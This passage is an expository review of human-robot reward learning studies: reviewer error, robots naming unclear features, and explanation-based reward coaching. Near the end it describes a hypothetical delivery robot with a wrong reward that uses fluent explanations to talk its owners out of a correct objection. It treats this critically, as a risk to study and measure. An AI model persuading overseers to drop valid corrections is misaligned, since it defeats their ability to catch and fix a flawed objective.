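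Whether people could do this remains untested, because all published results seem to come from simulated reviewers. Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. They averaged their results over 60 random starting points, with 64 or 256 rankings each time, and their proofs assume every answer is correct. In *REVEALE* (2023), their earlier workshop version, the reviewer is the person who demonstrated the task. The later version needs only someone who can reason about what makes a state good or bad. They call such assessments simple and effective for non-experts, but leave guarantees that allow for reviewers' mistakes to future work.

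Those mistakes could be serious, because under the rule for weighted sums, one wrong answer permanently gives the right reward a probability of zero. If a reviewer answers correctly 90% of the time, the right reward has a 48% chance of remaining possible after seven answers (0.9⁷) and about a 0.1% chance after 64. The version for neural networks is less strict, because it penalizes rewards that conflict with an answer instead of excluding them. A trial with people would also need to count how often they reject the explanation of R3, since a reviewer who has just learned to distrust small numbers may reject that too.

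### When the robot names what is unclear

Reviewing a reward is easier if the system shows which part needs attention. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned, and notes that watching the robot reveals only part of what it has learned. Two studies from 2026 tested whether it helps if the robot points out this gap.

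In the first, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, a robot arm learns to carry a mug across a table. The program measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the mug is always upright, the person was probably paying attention to that. If its distance from a laptop varies widely, either the person doesn't mind or they were too busy to control it. The program compares each feature's variation with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or didn't matter, and a language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The program then relearns the reward, relying on the new demonstrations for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

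Twelve people with moderate experience of robots took part, and each tried three versions in a counterbalanced order. In one, the robot just asked for more demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task to show what it had learned. In the third, it named the unclear feature. For each version, participants gave three demonstrations with distance from people as the unclear feature and three with distance from the laptop.

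The second study, from October, replaced demonstrations with questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot show two simulated paths and ask which was better. The robot either started with everything it had inferred from the demonstrations or discarded its conclusions about the poorly taught feature, so that its questions would focus on that feature. It also either named the feature before asking or didn't. Twelve people tried all four combinations, answering ten questions on each of two tasks per combination.

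| Study | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Naming the feature improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Demonstrations | Naming it reduces workload | Not supported (p = 0.48) |
| Demonstrations | People prefer it | Not supported (5 of 12 did) |
| Questions | Discarding doubtful conclusions improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
| Questions | Naming the feature improves the learned reward | Supported (p < 0.001) |
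| Questions | Naming it makes questions easier to answer | Supported (p = 0.002) |
| Questions | Naming it makes their purpose clearer | Supported (p = 0.026) |
| Questions | Naming it helps people express what the robot needs to learn | Not supported (p = 0.11) |
| Questions | People prefer it | Not supported (p = 0.23) |

The improvement in the first study was small. On a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths, the learned reward's performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.016 to 0.018 in the other two versions. Most of that difference came from how the program used the demonstrations, because it gave extra weight to the unclear feature only when the robot had named it. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant. The announcement may therefore have improved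 the results more through this weighting than by helping people give better demonstrations. The questions study leaves a similar doubt, because once Merker and colleagues' program names a feature, it interprets each answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

The version in which people watched the robot perform the task comes closer to testing detection. Participants knew all four objectives, and the researchers reminded them before each version, but after watching the robot they still frequently misidentified the feature it had learned poorly. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it.

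Naming the feature also reduced workload when people answered questions (p = 0.002), but not when they gave demonstrations. Questions with explanations were less physically demanding than explained demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7), which required people to move the arm by hand. But some participants disliked being told to focus on one feature, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. Merker and colleagues' simulations suggest this objection was reasonable. When only one feature was unclear, focused questions helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

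In both studies, the system identified what was missing and people supplied it. People looking for a wrong objective, by contrast, don't know which feature to examine or whether there is a fault at all. The researchers also gave the robot the right feature to name, but in simulations where the program wrongly classified a well-taught feature as unclear, it discarded correct information and started from a worse reward.

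The method would also miss the delivery robot's fault. Suppose the owners demonstrate ten deliveries in the old building and take the corridor every time. The number of steps on wood and the number in the hall are both always zero. Because neither number varies, the program would treat both as well taught and generate no questions about them.

### When the robot corrects the person

Sometimes a person misunderstands a reward that is correct. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, treat a person's bad move as a sign that they don't know part of the reward. Their program simulates players who each lack different parts and finds the one whose moves best match the person's. It then works out which single missing part would most improve the person's result if they learned it, and the robot explains that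 part.

The study tested this with 26 people at a university, all with a background in science or engineering and most fairly familiar with robots. Each person filled half of a six-by-six board with coloured blocks while a robot filled the other half. No colour could appear twice in the same row or touch itself, even diagonally. The robot had access to every solution and interrupted when a person was about to place a block that would make the game impossible to finish. It warned some people only that the move would lead to failure. It also told the others which rule they would end up breaking.

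Eight of ten games ended early when the robot gave only a warning, compared with two of ten when it gave a reason (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). People who got only warnings often ignored them because the move looked legal. One person who got reasons wrote, "I was able to trust him easily when he gave the reasons". People also rated the robot as more helpful when it gave reasons (p < 0.009), but not significantly more intelligent.

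Tabrez and colleagues' method requires the robot to have the complete true reward, and in this experiment its advice was always right. No participant heard a convincing reason for a bad move, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons informed people or only persuaded them. An explanation informs people if it makes them more likely to follow good advice than bad. Suppose reasons raise the share who follow good advice from 20% to 80%. If the share who follow bad advice also rises from 20% to 80%, people have become more obedient but no better at telling good advice from bad.

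These participants may have been better informed. They had learned the rules beforehand, so they could look at the board and check whether the robot's reason made sense. One participant wrote that they learned to think several moves ahead after the robot had helped once.

A delivery robot with the hall reward would use the same method to talk its owners out of a correct objection. When an owner steers it away from the library parquet and through the stone hall, the program searches for a part of the reward that the owner doesn't know, finds the penalty for the hall, and explains it, perhaps under the label "floor damage". It wouldn't infer that the owner is protecting the wood, because it models only people who don't know part of the reward, not people who value something the reward leaves out. An experimenter could measure how often owners give in by having robots with the wood reward and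 robots with the hall reward offer equally fluent reasons, then counting how many owners follow each.
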